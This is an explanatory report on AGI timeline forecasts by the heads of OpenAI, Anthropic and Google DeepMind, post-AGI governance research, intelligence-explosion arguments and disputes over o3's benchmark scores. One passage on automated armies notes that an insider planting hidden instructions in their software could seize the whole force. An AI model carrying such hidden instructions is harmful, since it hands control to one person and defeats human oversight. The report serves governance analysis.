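# AI company leaders' AGI predictions and the return of post-AGI governance research, 2024–2025

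## What is post-AGI governance, and why had it receded by early 2024?

Post-AGI governance is research on the institutions, rights and distribution of power that societies would need during and after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most cognitive work. Philosophers and a few political scientists had worked on such questions for well over a decade, many of them at a single institute in Oxford. By early 2024, much of the effort in AI governance had shifted to the more immediate problem of setting rules for models that companies were already selling. Researchers returned to the older questions in 2024 and 2025, while the heads of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, said publicly that AGI might be only a few years away.

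### The basic terms

Definitions of AGI differ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), one of the main texts in the return of post-AGI governance research, sets the bar at the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The best-known AGI question on Metaculus, a volunteer forecasting website, also requires robotics tests and a two-hour conversation in which the system passes for a human. A timeline is an estimate of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive, given as a date or as probabilities over dates. Two people who agree about the technology can give timelines years apart because only one of them includes robotics in the definition.

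An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress that begins when AI does much of the work of improving AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes years of advances compressed into months or less. It focuses on the software feedback loop, which needs no new chips. AI systems take over research tasks, as if the company had hired a larger and faster research staff. They find better algorithms and training methods, which produce AI systems that are even better at research. The company can put these new systems to work almost at once, whereas new chips depend on factories that take years to build.

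Researchers use up the easy ideas first, so the loop speeds up only if research effort grows fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty. Chan and colleagues measure this with *r*, the returns to research effort once AI does all the research. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, holds its pace if *r* is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, which would mean a tenfold speed-up within about a year and a half if nothing else got in the way. But researchers test ideas by running experiments on expensive hardware, which might well be an obstacle. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that a software-only explosion cannot happen, though Chan and colleagues regard that point as unsettled.

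So what would post-AGI governance actually govern? MacAskill and Moorhouse give a long list, and a few of its items convey the type.

One question in post-AGI governance is who should own resources in space. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so industry in space could eventually become far larger than industry on Earth. The first country or company to reach those resources could turn a temporary technical lead into lasting dominance without fighting anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse want international agreements in place well before anyone can do this.

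Post-AGI governance also includes the less familiar question of what rights digital minds, meaning AI systems whose interests might count morally, should have. Examples include whether they should be able to own property, earn wages or choose to be switched off. Voting is especially difficult because software can copy itself, so a rule of one vote per running copy would give power to whichever system copied itself fastest.

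Another question is who would command an automated army. A dictator today needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. Drones and robots built for total obedience would remove that check. They would also create new ways to stage a coup, since an insider who planted hidden instructions in the software could gain control of the whole force.

### Where these questions came from

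The idea of an intelligence explosion is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (usually dated to 1965 by later writers), the statistician I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design one better still. Good was hopeful about this prospect and opened the article by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

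The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its book-length treatment, and a much darker one. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, treated the growth of a system's intelligence as the effort going into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it, which is close kin to the race that *r* now measures. The danger point comes when the system itself supplies most of the effort. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a largely admiring review, collected the objections of the day. The economist Robin Hanson thought innovation too widely distributed for any single project to outrun the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies AI progress, found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology buys faster progress in it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suspected that AI research might one day hit a wall of complexity. (Bengio is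 now one of the co-authors of Chan and colleagues' paper, which treats an explosion as a serious possibility.)

Brundage also thought that newspaper critics had missed Bostrom's argument when they responded by listing what AI could not yet do. AI might be decades away, but if making it safe was hard enough, the work should start now. The original case for this research therefore did not depend on a short timeline. Brundage was less impressed by the chapters on society and policy, which he found lucid but abstract, with little anyone could act on.

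The next generation of researchers had to supply something to act on. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, drew up a research agenda for the Centre for the Governance of AI, then a group inside Bostrom's institute. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he said the group had almost a dozen people. The agenda has three clusters of questions: what the technology might do, how firms and states will compete over it, and "AI ideal governance", or the institutions humanity would choose if it could cooperate. Much of what people now call post-AGI governance is in the last cluster. Dafoe asked whose values a global regime should serve, how to stop it from becoming totalitarian, and whether states could commit to sharing future wealth before anyone knew who would hold it. He admitted that this cluster was the least developed, both in his document and in the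 field.

His timelines were long by later standards. He relied on a survey in which the median AI researcher gave about a 10% chance that AI would be better than all humans at all tasks within a decade, and 25% within two. He warned readers not to treat the numbers as especially reliable, because nobody had shown that the respondents were good at forecasting, but he considered a 10% chance by 2028 high enough to take seriously.

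### Why attention moved to current models

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that sorted systems by use, with the heaviest duties in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. This was a poor fit for general models, which have many uses. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a public chatbot, in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Legislators' constituents were now using a product that draft laws barely covered.

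Lawmakers wanted rules they could put into a bill. A US Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in May 2023. In June the European Parliament added duties for general-purpose models to its version of the AI Act, and in October President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above a set amount of computation. Rules like these, for the most capable current models, are called frontier AI regulation. Governance researchers were among the few people with draft answers on where to set such a threshold, which tests a model should undergo, and how well a company must guard its model files against theft. In November the British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of such models, and Britain and the United States announced institutes to test them.

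In 2018, Dafoe had advised researchers to favour questions that "directly inform urgent policy decisions". There were many such questions in 2023, and post-AGI governance probably seemed remote by comparison. He had also described near-term security problems as "lite" versions of the transformative ones, so researchers could switch to them without feeling that they had abandoned their original concerns. The timing suggests that the demand for rules drew people away from the longer-run questions. This is an inference, but it seems fairly safe for a field this small.

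Concern about extreme outcomes also persisted. In May 2023, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The question of what happens after AGI arrives, if things go tolerably well, received less attention. Some work on it continued, including the propositions on digital minds and society that Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2022.

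The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded at Oxford in 2005, closed on 16 April 2024. The institute attributed the closure to university administration rather than to fading interest in its ideas. The Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. By then the governance centre had left to become an independent body, as The Decoder reported. The freeze probably affected the subject, because the place most associated with the long-run questions could not hire anyone to work on them in the years when AI became a major political issue.

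### Four kinds of evidence

Claims about how soon AGI will come rest on evidence of very different quality. It helps to sort the evidence by who produced it.

- A leader forecast is a public statement by the head of an AI company about when AGI will arrive. In October 2024 Amodei wrote that what he calls "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026.
- A developer-reported result is a test score or efficiency estimate from the company that built the model. Anthropic has informally estimated that improvements made after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools, are worth a threefold gain in efficiency every year.
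- An outside measurement is a test that somebody other than the developer runs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, runs models on GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite its results for the claim that the best models went from near guesswork in early 2023 to beating people with doctoral training two years later.
- An independent forecast is a timeline from people who do not work for an AI developer. On 5 February 2025 the median forecast on the Metaculus question stood at mid-2030.

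These sources are not fully independent. Metaculus forecasters read the news, and OpenAI's announcements are a good part of it. If the median forecast moves a few days after Altman says AGI is close, the change may reflect his statement rather than a separate judgment. Outside testers can test only the models a company lets them use, usually after the company has published its own scores.

Outside estimates of AI progress also rely partly on developers' numbers. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI training improves as if raw computation were growing more than thirtyfold a year, which they calculate by multiplying three trends. Computation in notable training runs grows about 4.5 times a year, and better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. Together these give a little over tenfold growth, and the third trend is Anthropic's informal estimate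 of a further threefold gain. Without Anthropic's estimate, the growth rate falls by two thirds, which is still very fast. The 4.5 figure also comes partly from developers, since it mixes official disclosures with informal guesses. Its 90% confidence interval for 2022 to 2024 runs from 1.5 to 11.8.

The paper by Chan and colleagues illustrates how hard the separation has become. Most of them work at universities and nonprofits, but Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic are co-authors. To show that AI is automating AI research, they rely heavily on company figures, such as Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026. They have little choice because, as they point out, much of the relevant data exists only inside the companies. Such ties date back to at least 2018, when Dafoe gave special thanks in his research agenda to contributors including Dario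 Amodei, then at OpenAI.

What AI developers said about themselves may have caused researchers to return to post-AGI governance, justified their return, or both, and people easily confuse the two. The cause is a historical question about who read what, who offered funding, and whether researchers would have returned had the company heads kept quiet. Whether the return was justified depends on whether enough evidence remains without the developers' own claims. For example, a researcher might take up space law because a chief executive's blog post alarmed her, and then find that outside measurements gave her good enough reason. Another might have worked on digital minds all along, and still cite Anthropic's threefold estimate when a funder asks why the work is urgent now.

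## What did the heads of AI companies say about when AGI would arrive?

In January 2024 Sam Altman told an audience at Davos that AGI would come in the "reasonably close-ish future", and that it would change the world much less than people expected. Over three weeks a year later, Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis each estimated that AGI was five years away or less. Hassabis soon went back to an estimate of five to ten years, and by August 2025 Altman no longer thought AGI was a useful term.

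The three men had different systems in mind, and some of their best-known sentences contain no date. Press reports often put such figures side by side, which makes them look like three guesses at the same date, and headlines tend to leave out the hedges, so the exact wording matters.

### Autumn 2024

In September 2024 Altman published a blog post on what he called the Intelligence Age. OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model, less than two weeks earlier. (A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.) Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days (!)", that it might take longer, and that he was confident of getting there. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any human, which is well beyond AGI, and he gave no date for AGI.

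Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’ away*, calculated that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 days is just under 14. Counted from Altman's post, that range runs from early 2030 to mid-2038, but he also wrote that "it may take longer", so his prediction has no upper limit.

In his October essay on the benefits of AI, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", but added in the same sentence that there were ways it could take "much longer". He then set the question aside, assumed that powerful AI would arrive reasonably soon, and wrote about the five to ten years after that. In *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*, The Decoder gave the hedge as much prominence as the date and took it as an admission that Amodei had no clear timeline either.

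Giving an earliest date commits the speaker to very little. Someone who saw a 5% chance of powerful AI by the end of 2026, and thought 2040 more likely, could honestly have written the same sentence. Judging by his later statements, Amodei probably expected it much sooner than 2040, but readers could not have learned this from the essay.

Hassabis gave the longest estimate of the three. That autumn he put AGI about ten years away, which means around 2034.

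### Three weeks in January 2025

In *Reflections*, a blog post published on 5 January 2025 that looked back on two years of ChatGPT, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". The sentence expresses confidence about method rather than timing, though it became one of the most quoted of the period and people often treat it as a forecast. A civil engineer may know how to build a bridge without knowing when it will open, because that also depends on money, permits and ground conditions.

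Altman made one dated prediction in the post, that AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves rather than only answering questions, might "join the workforce" before the end of 2025 and make a real difference to what companies produce. He also wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, for superintelligence, again without giving a date.

Altman gave his forecast for AGI in a Bloomberg interview published the same day. He said AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's coming term as president, so by January 2029. This was more specific than the account in Marketing AI Institute's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is “Confident We Know How to Build AGI”*, which reported him as repeating in the interview that AGI was near. The interview had partly prompted the blog post, where Altman thanks the interviewer, Josh Tyrangiel.

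Two weeks later, on 20 January, Altman complained on X that the hype had got out of control. He wrote that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the following month, and asked his followers to cut their expectations 100x. This doesn't contradict what he wrote on 5 January, since a company can know how to build something and expect to finish within four years without having it yet. But that post had presumably contributed to the expectations he now wanted people to cut.

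At Davos that week, Amodei told CNBC that AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" would emerge in the "next two or three years", as Browne (2025) reported in *AI that can match humans at any task*. This prediction was firmer than the one in his essay because it gave a window, roughly January 2027 to January 2028. It also described an easier target than the essay, which had set the bar above Nobel Prize winners.

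Hassabis gave his shortest estimate on 23 January, when he told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that AGI was "probably a handful of years away". Asked whether that meant a couple of years, he said "probably three to five years away", which was half his autumn figure or less. But he also said that current systems were still surprisingly weak in some areas and lacked several things AGI would need, including reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory. He did not think anyone would reach AGI in 2025.

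The futurist Ray Kurzweil had already predicted in a 2005 book that AI would reach human level around 2029 (Fortune, 2026), and Altman's and Hassabis's January figures fit that date quite well. But the company heads were trying to build AGI themselves and could see results that outsiders could not.

### How "could" became "will" at Anthropic

On 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) included Amodei's view in its official advice to the US government, responding to a request from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for ideas for a national AI plan. The company anticipated that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the introduction, it wrote more bluntly, "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration." The two statements are compatible if Anthropic thought 2026 was the earliest likely date and was nearly certain that AGI-like systems would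 exist by January 2029, when the administration's term ends.

Anthropic then published a summary of the submission on its website. The company wrote that it expected that powerful AI systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and it credited this forecast to Amodei's essay. But Amodei made no such forecast in the essay. He gave 2026 as an early possibility, with a large hedge, and declined to discuss the matter further. Five months later, Anthropic had dropped the hedge and narrowed "2027" to "early 2027".

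This may just have been careless summarising, since people who write company web pages like short sentences. But a busy official would probably have read the summary first, and might not have read the full submission.

Anthropic's submission to the White House also set a lower bar for powerful AI than Amodei's essay had. In the essay, powerful AI is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", while in the submission it only has to match one. Amodei had also required that the system could run as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Anthropic kept his phrase for this, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", but left the copies and the speed out of its list of properties. So Anthropic's 2025 prediction is about a somewhat weaker system than Amodei's 2024 prediction.

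The dates also supported specific requests, such as Anthropic's calls for tighter controls on chip exports and for 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027. A government that expected powerful AI in 2040 would have had much less reason to act quickly on either.

### Spring and summer 2025

In March, Browne reported that Hassabis, who had recently said three to five years, now expected AGI in the next five or ten, with "quite a lot of research work" still to do. Five years appears in both ranges, so he may not have changed his mind very much, but the middle of the range rose from four years to seven or eight. TeamDay's summary of *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, a conversation from late in the year, again gives five to ten years. If he meant the range literally both times, his expected date moved back by most of a year between March and that conversation.

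On 10 June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". The post gives dates only for smaller steps, and he is less confident about the later ones. He wrote that agents that do real cognitive work had already arrived in 2025, that systems that can "figure out novel insights" would likely arrive in 2026, and that robots that do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. The post gives no date for AGI, though a passing remark implies that the world already had something close to it.

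The June post also describes the software feedback loop. Altman thought the most significant use of advanced AI might be to speed up AI research, and asked readers to imagine doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month. He said that people using AI tools to build better AI is not the same as a system rewriting its own code without help, but he called the current stage "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

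Amodei had been more skeptical about this in his essay. He thought that powerful AI would probably help build still more powerful AI, but that the effect on the world would be smaller than people imagine, and he rejected the idea that the world would change within days. Cells grow at a fixed speed and clinical trials take years, however intelligent the AI is. This disagreement arguably matters more for post-AGI governance than a difference of a year or two in the predicted date, because the speed of change determines how long institutions would have to react.

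The table converts the dated statements into calendar years.

| Date | Speaker | What was to arrive | Timing given | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Altman | Superintelligence | "a few thousand days", possibly longer | About 2030 to 2038, or later |
| Autumn 2024 | Hassabis | AGI | About ten years | Around 2034 |
| October 2024 | Amodei | Powerful AI | "as early as 2026", possibly "much longer" | 2026 at the earliest |
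| January 2025 | Altman | AGI | Probably during Trump's term | By January 2029 |
| January 2025 | Amodei | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | "next two or three years" | 2027 to 2028 |
| January 2025 | Hassabis | AGI | "three to five years" | 2028 to 2030 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Powerful AI | "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Late 2026 or 2027 at the earliest |
| March 2025 | Hassabis | AGI | Five or ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
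| June 2025 | Altman | Systems with novel insights | "likely" in 2026 | 2026 |

By the spring of 2025, the forecasts differed more than the headlines suggested. The earliest date in Hassabis's March forecast was about two years after the latest date in Amodei's January forecast.

### What each of them meant

Part of that gap comes from definitions. OpenAI has traditionally defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", a definition TIME quoted in its report on Altman's January post. This definition is based on job performance and doesn't require brilliance, but the system must outperform people across more than half of the economy. It doesn't specify whether "most" refers to hours, wages or types of job.

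Altman used a looser version. In *Three Observations*, a February 2025 blog post, he called AGI "a weakly defined term" and said that OpenAI generally meant a system that could tackle increasingly complex problems, "at human level, in many fields". Matching humans is a lower bar than outperforming them, and "many fields" may be fewer than "most". In a footnote, he said he did not intend to change the definitions in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. He needed the footnote because that contract attached commercial consequences to AGI, so a casual remark about the term could have looked like a legal claim.

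Amodei defines "powerful AI" by its intellect and independence. It must surpass Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and be able to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. It can use a computer as a person working from home would. It must take on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks and ask for clarification when necessary, as a good employee does. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

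Hassabis set the strictest standard. He told Kantrowitz that AGI must have all human cognitive capabilities and perform consistently across them. A system that wins mathematics prizes but fails at a child's puzzle would not qualify. Solving problems that other people have posed would not be enough either. AI could already play Go at world-champion level, but Hassabis asked whether it could have invented Go, or come up with relativity from the information Einstein had.

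In a hypothetical case, companies use an AI system released in 2028 to keep their books, write software, settle insurance claims, draft contracts and run warehouses full of robots. It works for weeks without supervision and does better than human staff in jobs that make up 60% of all wages. But it has never had an original scientific idea. If it were trained only on the physics of 1900, it would do excellent calculations with that physics but never get to relativity.

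This system would satisfy OpenAI's definition, and Altman could fairly claim that his forecast to Bloomberg had come true. By Hassabis's definition, AGI would not have arrived, and the period he predicted in March 2025 would not yet have begun. Amodei would presumably also say that AGI had not arrived, since being excellent at bookkeeping does not make a system more capable than Nobel Prize winners.

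A system could also pass Amodei's test without passing OpenAI's. A million AI geniuses in a data centre might cure diseases but be unable to fit a boiler or lift a patient out of bed. If physical work counts and good robots are not yet available, people could remain better at most economically valuable work for some years.

The difference has practical consequences for governance. The bookkeeping system would put a great many people out of work and raise urgent questions about income and tax, but it might do little to speed up AI research, so it would not necessarily start an intelligence explosion. Amodei's geniuses might start one while most workers still had jobs.

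### The retreat from the term

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Altman told reporters that the model was generally intelligent but could not keep learning from new experience after its release, which he thought AGI should be able to do. OpenAI's traditional definition of AGI does not include this condition. Altman had presumably meant that definition in January, when he was confident he knew how to build AGI.

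The next day CNBC asked him whether GPT-5 had brought the company closer to AGI. He answered that AGI was "not a super-useful term" and that companies and people define it differently. He mentioned one definition, AI doing a significant share of the world's work, but objected that work itself keeps changing.

The complaint is fair, as the 2028 example shows, but it was also convenient. GPT-5 got a lukewarm reception from many users, which gave Altman an obvious reason to talk about something other than how close it was to AGI. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each reason mattered to him. But the remark was less of a reversal than it seemed at the time, since he had already called the term weakly defined in February. Amodei had avoided it since at least October 2024 because he considered it imprecise and thought it had gathered "a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype".

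OpenAI kept its ambitions when Altman changed his vocabulary. On 28 October 2025 the company announced internal goals of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman said OpenAI might totally fail to meet these targets. Outsiders can infer from them what the company is trying to do and roughly where it will send its staff and chips, but not how likely it thinks success is, because managers often choose dates that they have perhaps a one in three chance of meeting.

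These targets were nonetheless more informative than another AGI date for anyone worried about an intelligence explosion. The software feedback loop starts with AI that does AI research, and OpenAI had now said publicly when it hoped to build such AI.

Although Altman considered the term "AGI" not very useful, it remained in OpenAI's legal documents. On the same day in October, the company announced a revised agreement with Microsoft that requires an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI.

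The other two company heads, Amodei and Hassabis, kept discussing the subject, using various names for it. In January 2026 they appeared together at Davos in a session called The Day After AGI, where Hassabis said the world would be in "uncharted territory" once AGI arrived, according to a World Economic Forum transcript. The same month, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was "about to be handed almost unimaginable power".

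In December 2025 Altman suggested to Kantrowitz that AGI had more or less already arrived without changing the world very much, and that people should now agree on a definition of superintelligence. In July 2026 Fortune reported that, for the first time in more than a decade, he was thinking about what comes next, beyond superintelligence.

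## What did the reasoning models of 2024 show, and who measured it?

OpenAI announced o3, its second reasoning model, sixteen days before Altman wrote that he was confident about how to build AGI. The announced scores were far above those of earlier systems, but OpenAI ran most of the tests itself, on a version of o3 that it never sold. It announced a score of 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI measured about 10% when it tested the o3 that customers could use. Outside tests also found large gains, though, and some of the conclusions that governance researchers drew hold at either score because they depend on how reasoning models work.

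### How a reasoning model learns

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, a stage that developers call pre-training. A reasoning model then goes through a further stage. The developer collects problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a puzzle with a numerical solution or a programming task with tests that the code must pass. Training then repeats these steps a great many times:

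1. The model writes out its working, or chain of thought, and then gives an answer.
2. A program checks the answer.
3. If the answer is right, the training algorithm adjusts the model so that working of that kind becomes more likely.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, reports that the model learned through reinforcement learning to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and switch approach when stuck. Suppose a model tries a geometry problem sixteen times and gets it right twice, both times because it checked its result by a second method. Reinforcement learning then makes the model a little more likely to check its result next time, although nobody told it to.

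Earlier models made too many errors for reinforcement learning on long solutions to work. A model that gets 90% of its steps right will finish a 50-step solution without a mistake about once in 200 attempts, so the algorithm has almost no correct solutions to reinforce. At 99% per step, the success rate is about 60%. OpenAI did not publish its full method, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced many of o1's results with a fairly simple version of it and published a description. This gave outsiders evidence independent of OpenAI that the method worked.

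Once a model can reason at length, its owner can also improve its answers by using more computing time on each question. The owner can let the model write a longer chain of thought, or have it attempt the question many times and choose among the answers. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for the best American school mathematicians, OpenAI reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer out of 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and using a second program to pick the best of 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model without this training, solved about 12%.

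When OpenAI plotted accuracy against computing time on a logarithmic scale, accuracy climbed smoothly, so each further step up requires multiplying the computing time.

### Had progress stalled?

Reports that AI progress was slowing appeared between the announcements of o1 and o3. Toby Ord (2025), a researcher at Oxford, summarised them in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. Unnamed employees at leading companies had told Reuters that pre-training runs much larger than GPT-4's were producing only modest gains, perhaps too small to justify releasing the resulting models.

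Ord suggests that companies were running short of good text. The indexed web still held about thirty times as much text as a GPT-4-level model uses, but much of it was of poor quality. He cites court documents in which Meta's staff called a library of pirated books "essential" for matching the best models.

On 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3, *The Wall Street Journal* reported delays to GPT-5. The delays were compatible with o3's results because the reported trouble was with pre-training, while the new gains came from reinforcement learning and longer thinking. *We are in a New Paradigm of AI Progress*, a post from the same day, argued that progress had become "illegible" rather than stopped. Models had improved only slightly at everyday tasks but a great deal at technical mathematics, science and programming, so people who used chatbots to write emails would hardly have noticed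 the change.

The public evidence for and against a stall was rather thin. Reports of the stall relied on anonymous employees, and most of the scores that seemed to refute them came from a company that was selling a product.

### The o1 and o3 scores

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September and presented o3 in a livestream on 20 December. The main o3 scores are in Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, a machine transcript of the livestream. Willison (2024), in *Live blog*, recorded the charts as they appeared, and SiliconANGLE (2024) gives the exact FrontierMath figure and the size of the programming gain. The ARC-AGI-1 results come from ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark.

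| Benchmark | What it tests | Earlier score | New score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics for school students | 12% (GPT-4o) | 74% (o1) | OpenAI |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics | 50.6% (GPT-4o) | 77.3% (o1) | OpenAI |
| GPQA Diamond | As above | 78.0% (o1) | 87.7% (o3) | OpenAI |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software projects | 48.9% (o1) | 71.7% (o3) | OpenAI |
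| FrontierMath | Unpublished problems, many at research level | About 2% (best earlier model) | 25.2% (o3) | OpenAI |
| ARC-AGI-1, about $26 per task | Visual puzzles with an unfamiliar rule | 32% (o1) | 75.7% (o3 preview) | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-1, about $4,560 per task | As above | 32% (o1) | 87.5% (o3 preview) | ARC Prize |

(The two o1 figures for GPQA Diamond differ presumably because the higher one is a majority vote over 64 answers.)

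OpenAI also gave the GPQA Diamond questions to people with doctorates, and o1 was the first model to beat them. The company warned that this does not make o1 more capable than a PhD holder in general. The score rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics, but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. Long chains of reasoning probably help a model more with a calculation than with a biological fact it never learned. In a separate trial, human judges did not prefer the early o1 to GPT-4o on some ordinary writing tasks.

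The ARC-AGI-1 result is the best evidence in the table for o3 because someone other than OpenAI produced it. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but GPT-4o had scored only 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports results on 100 unpublished puzzles. o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times as much computing.

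People charge about $5 to solve one of these puzzles. This version of o3 never went on sale, so ARC Prize estimated its cost, and has revised the estimate twice. In a second post that day, Willison recorded the original estimate for the cheaper setting, which was $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. The figures in the table use the later price of a related model.

François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but wrote that o3 was not AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles. The score should also be discounted somewhat because OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Entrants in a public contest had also shown that many specialised programs, each using little compute, could together reach 81% on a different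 private set of puzzles.

OpenAI released o3 to customers in April 2025 and confirmed to ARC Prize that it was a different model from the December preview, adapted for chat and other products, and that users could not get as much computing time per question. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released model scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on its medium one. On the high setting it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a fair score. The low and medium settings both scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor. The medium score was still well above o1's 32%, but the released model was noticeably weaker than the one announced in December.

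### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, with problems by more than 60 mathematicians. The problems were new and unpublished, so they could not have entered a model's training data from the web. The best models at the time solved about 2%. In OpenAI's livestream about o3, Mark Chen, the company's head of research, said the model could get over 25% "in aggressive test time settings". The darker part of o3's bar in OpenAI's chart reached only about 7%. This was presumably the score for a single attempt, but the company did not explain the shading.

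OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark, FrontierMath. Epoch AI disclosed this in an update to its paper on the day of the o3 announcement, but many contributors first learned of it in January from *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post by an Epoch contractor. The contractor wrote that most people who worked on the problems had believed that Epoch would keep them fully private and that only Epoch would run the test. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

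Epoch AI described the arrangement in its reply, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see both the problems and the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing, for which OpenAI would get only the problems. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the sponsorship, which it requested before the November launch but received only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch conceded that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was involved, and that it should have been more open with them.

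The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* describes a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train o3 on the FrontierMath answers. An OpenAI researcher said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data at all to guide the development of o1 or o3. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but The Decoder quotes him as saying that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had run its own test on the reserved problems.

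In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent assessment of o3. He was about half right. Epoch tested o3 in April 2025, once anyone could pay to use it, and published a score of about 10% on 18 April. But this was not the December system, and nobody outside OpenAI seems to have reproduced the 25% result.

Several innocent explanations could account for the gap. Both the model and the test had changed, according to Crouse (2025) in *OpenAI’s o3*. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reports that OpenAI said the released o3 was "tuned for speed". Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used more computing time or better software around the model, and that OpenAI tested on 180 problems while Epoch used 290.

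The change of problems cannot explain the whole gap. A quarter of the original 180 problems is 45, while a tenth of the larger set of 290 is 29. Even if all 29 of the released o3's correct answers were on original problems, it would have scored only 16% on those 180, assuming they all stayed in the larger set. So the model, the computing time or the surrounding software must also have mattered. There was a similar gap for o3-mini, a smaller model for which OpenAI reported 32%. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch's comment on its different result for that model: "We lack full insight into their methods."

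The gap between 25% and 10% is weak evidence of cheating, because a company that had trained its model on most of the solutions would probably have scored far above 25%. The progress was also real, since 10% is about five times the previous best. But the 25% was the most favourable of several possible figures, and it came from a set-up that customers could not buy and outsiders could not inspect. Most press reports left out the phrase about aggressive settings.

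Many people also overestimated the difficulty of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that about 20% of the problems are at undergraduate level and only 40% at research level. A model could therefore score 25% without solving any research-level problems, and OpenAI did not publish a breakdown showing whether o3 solved any.

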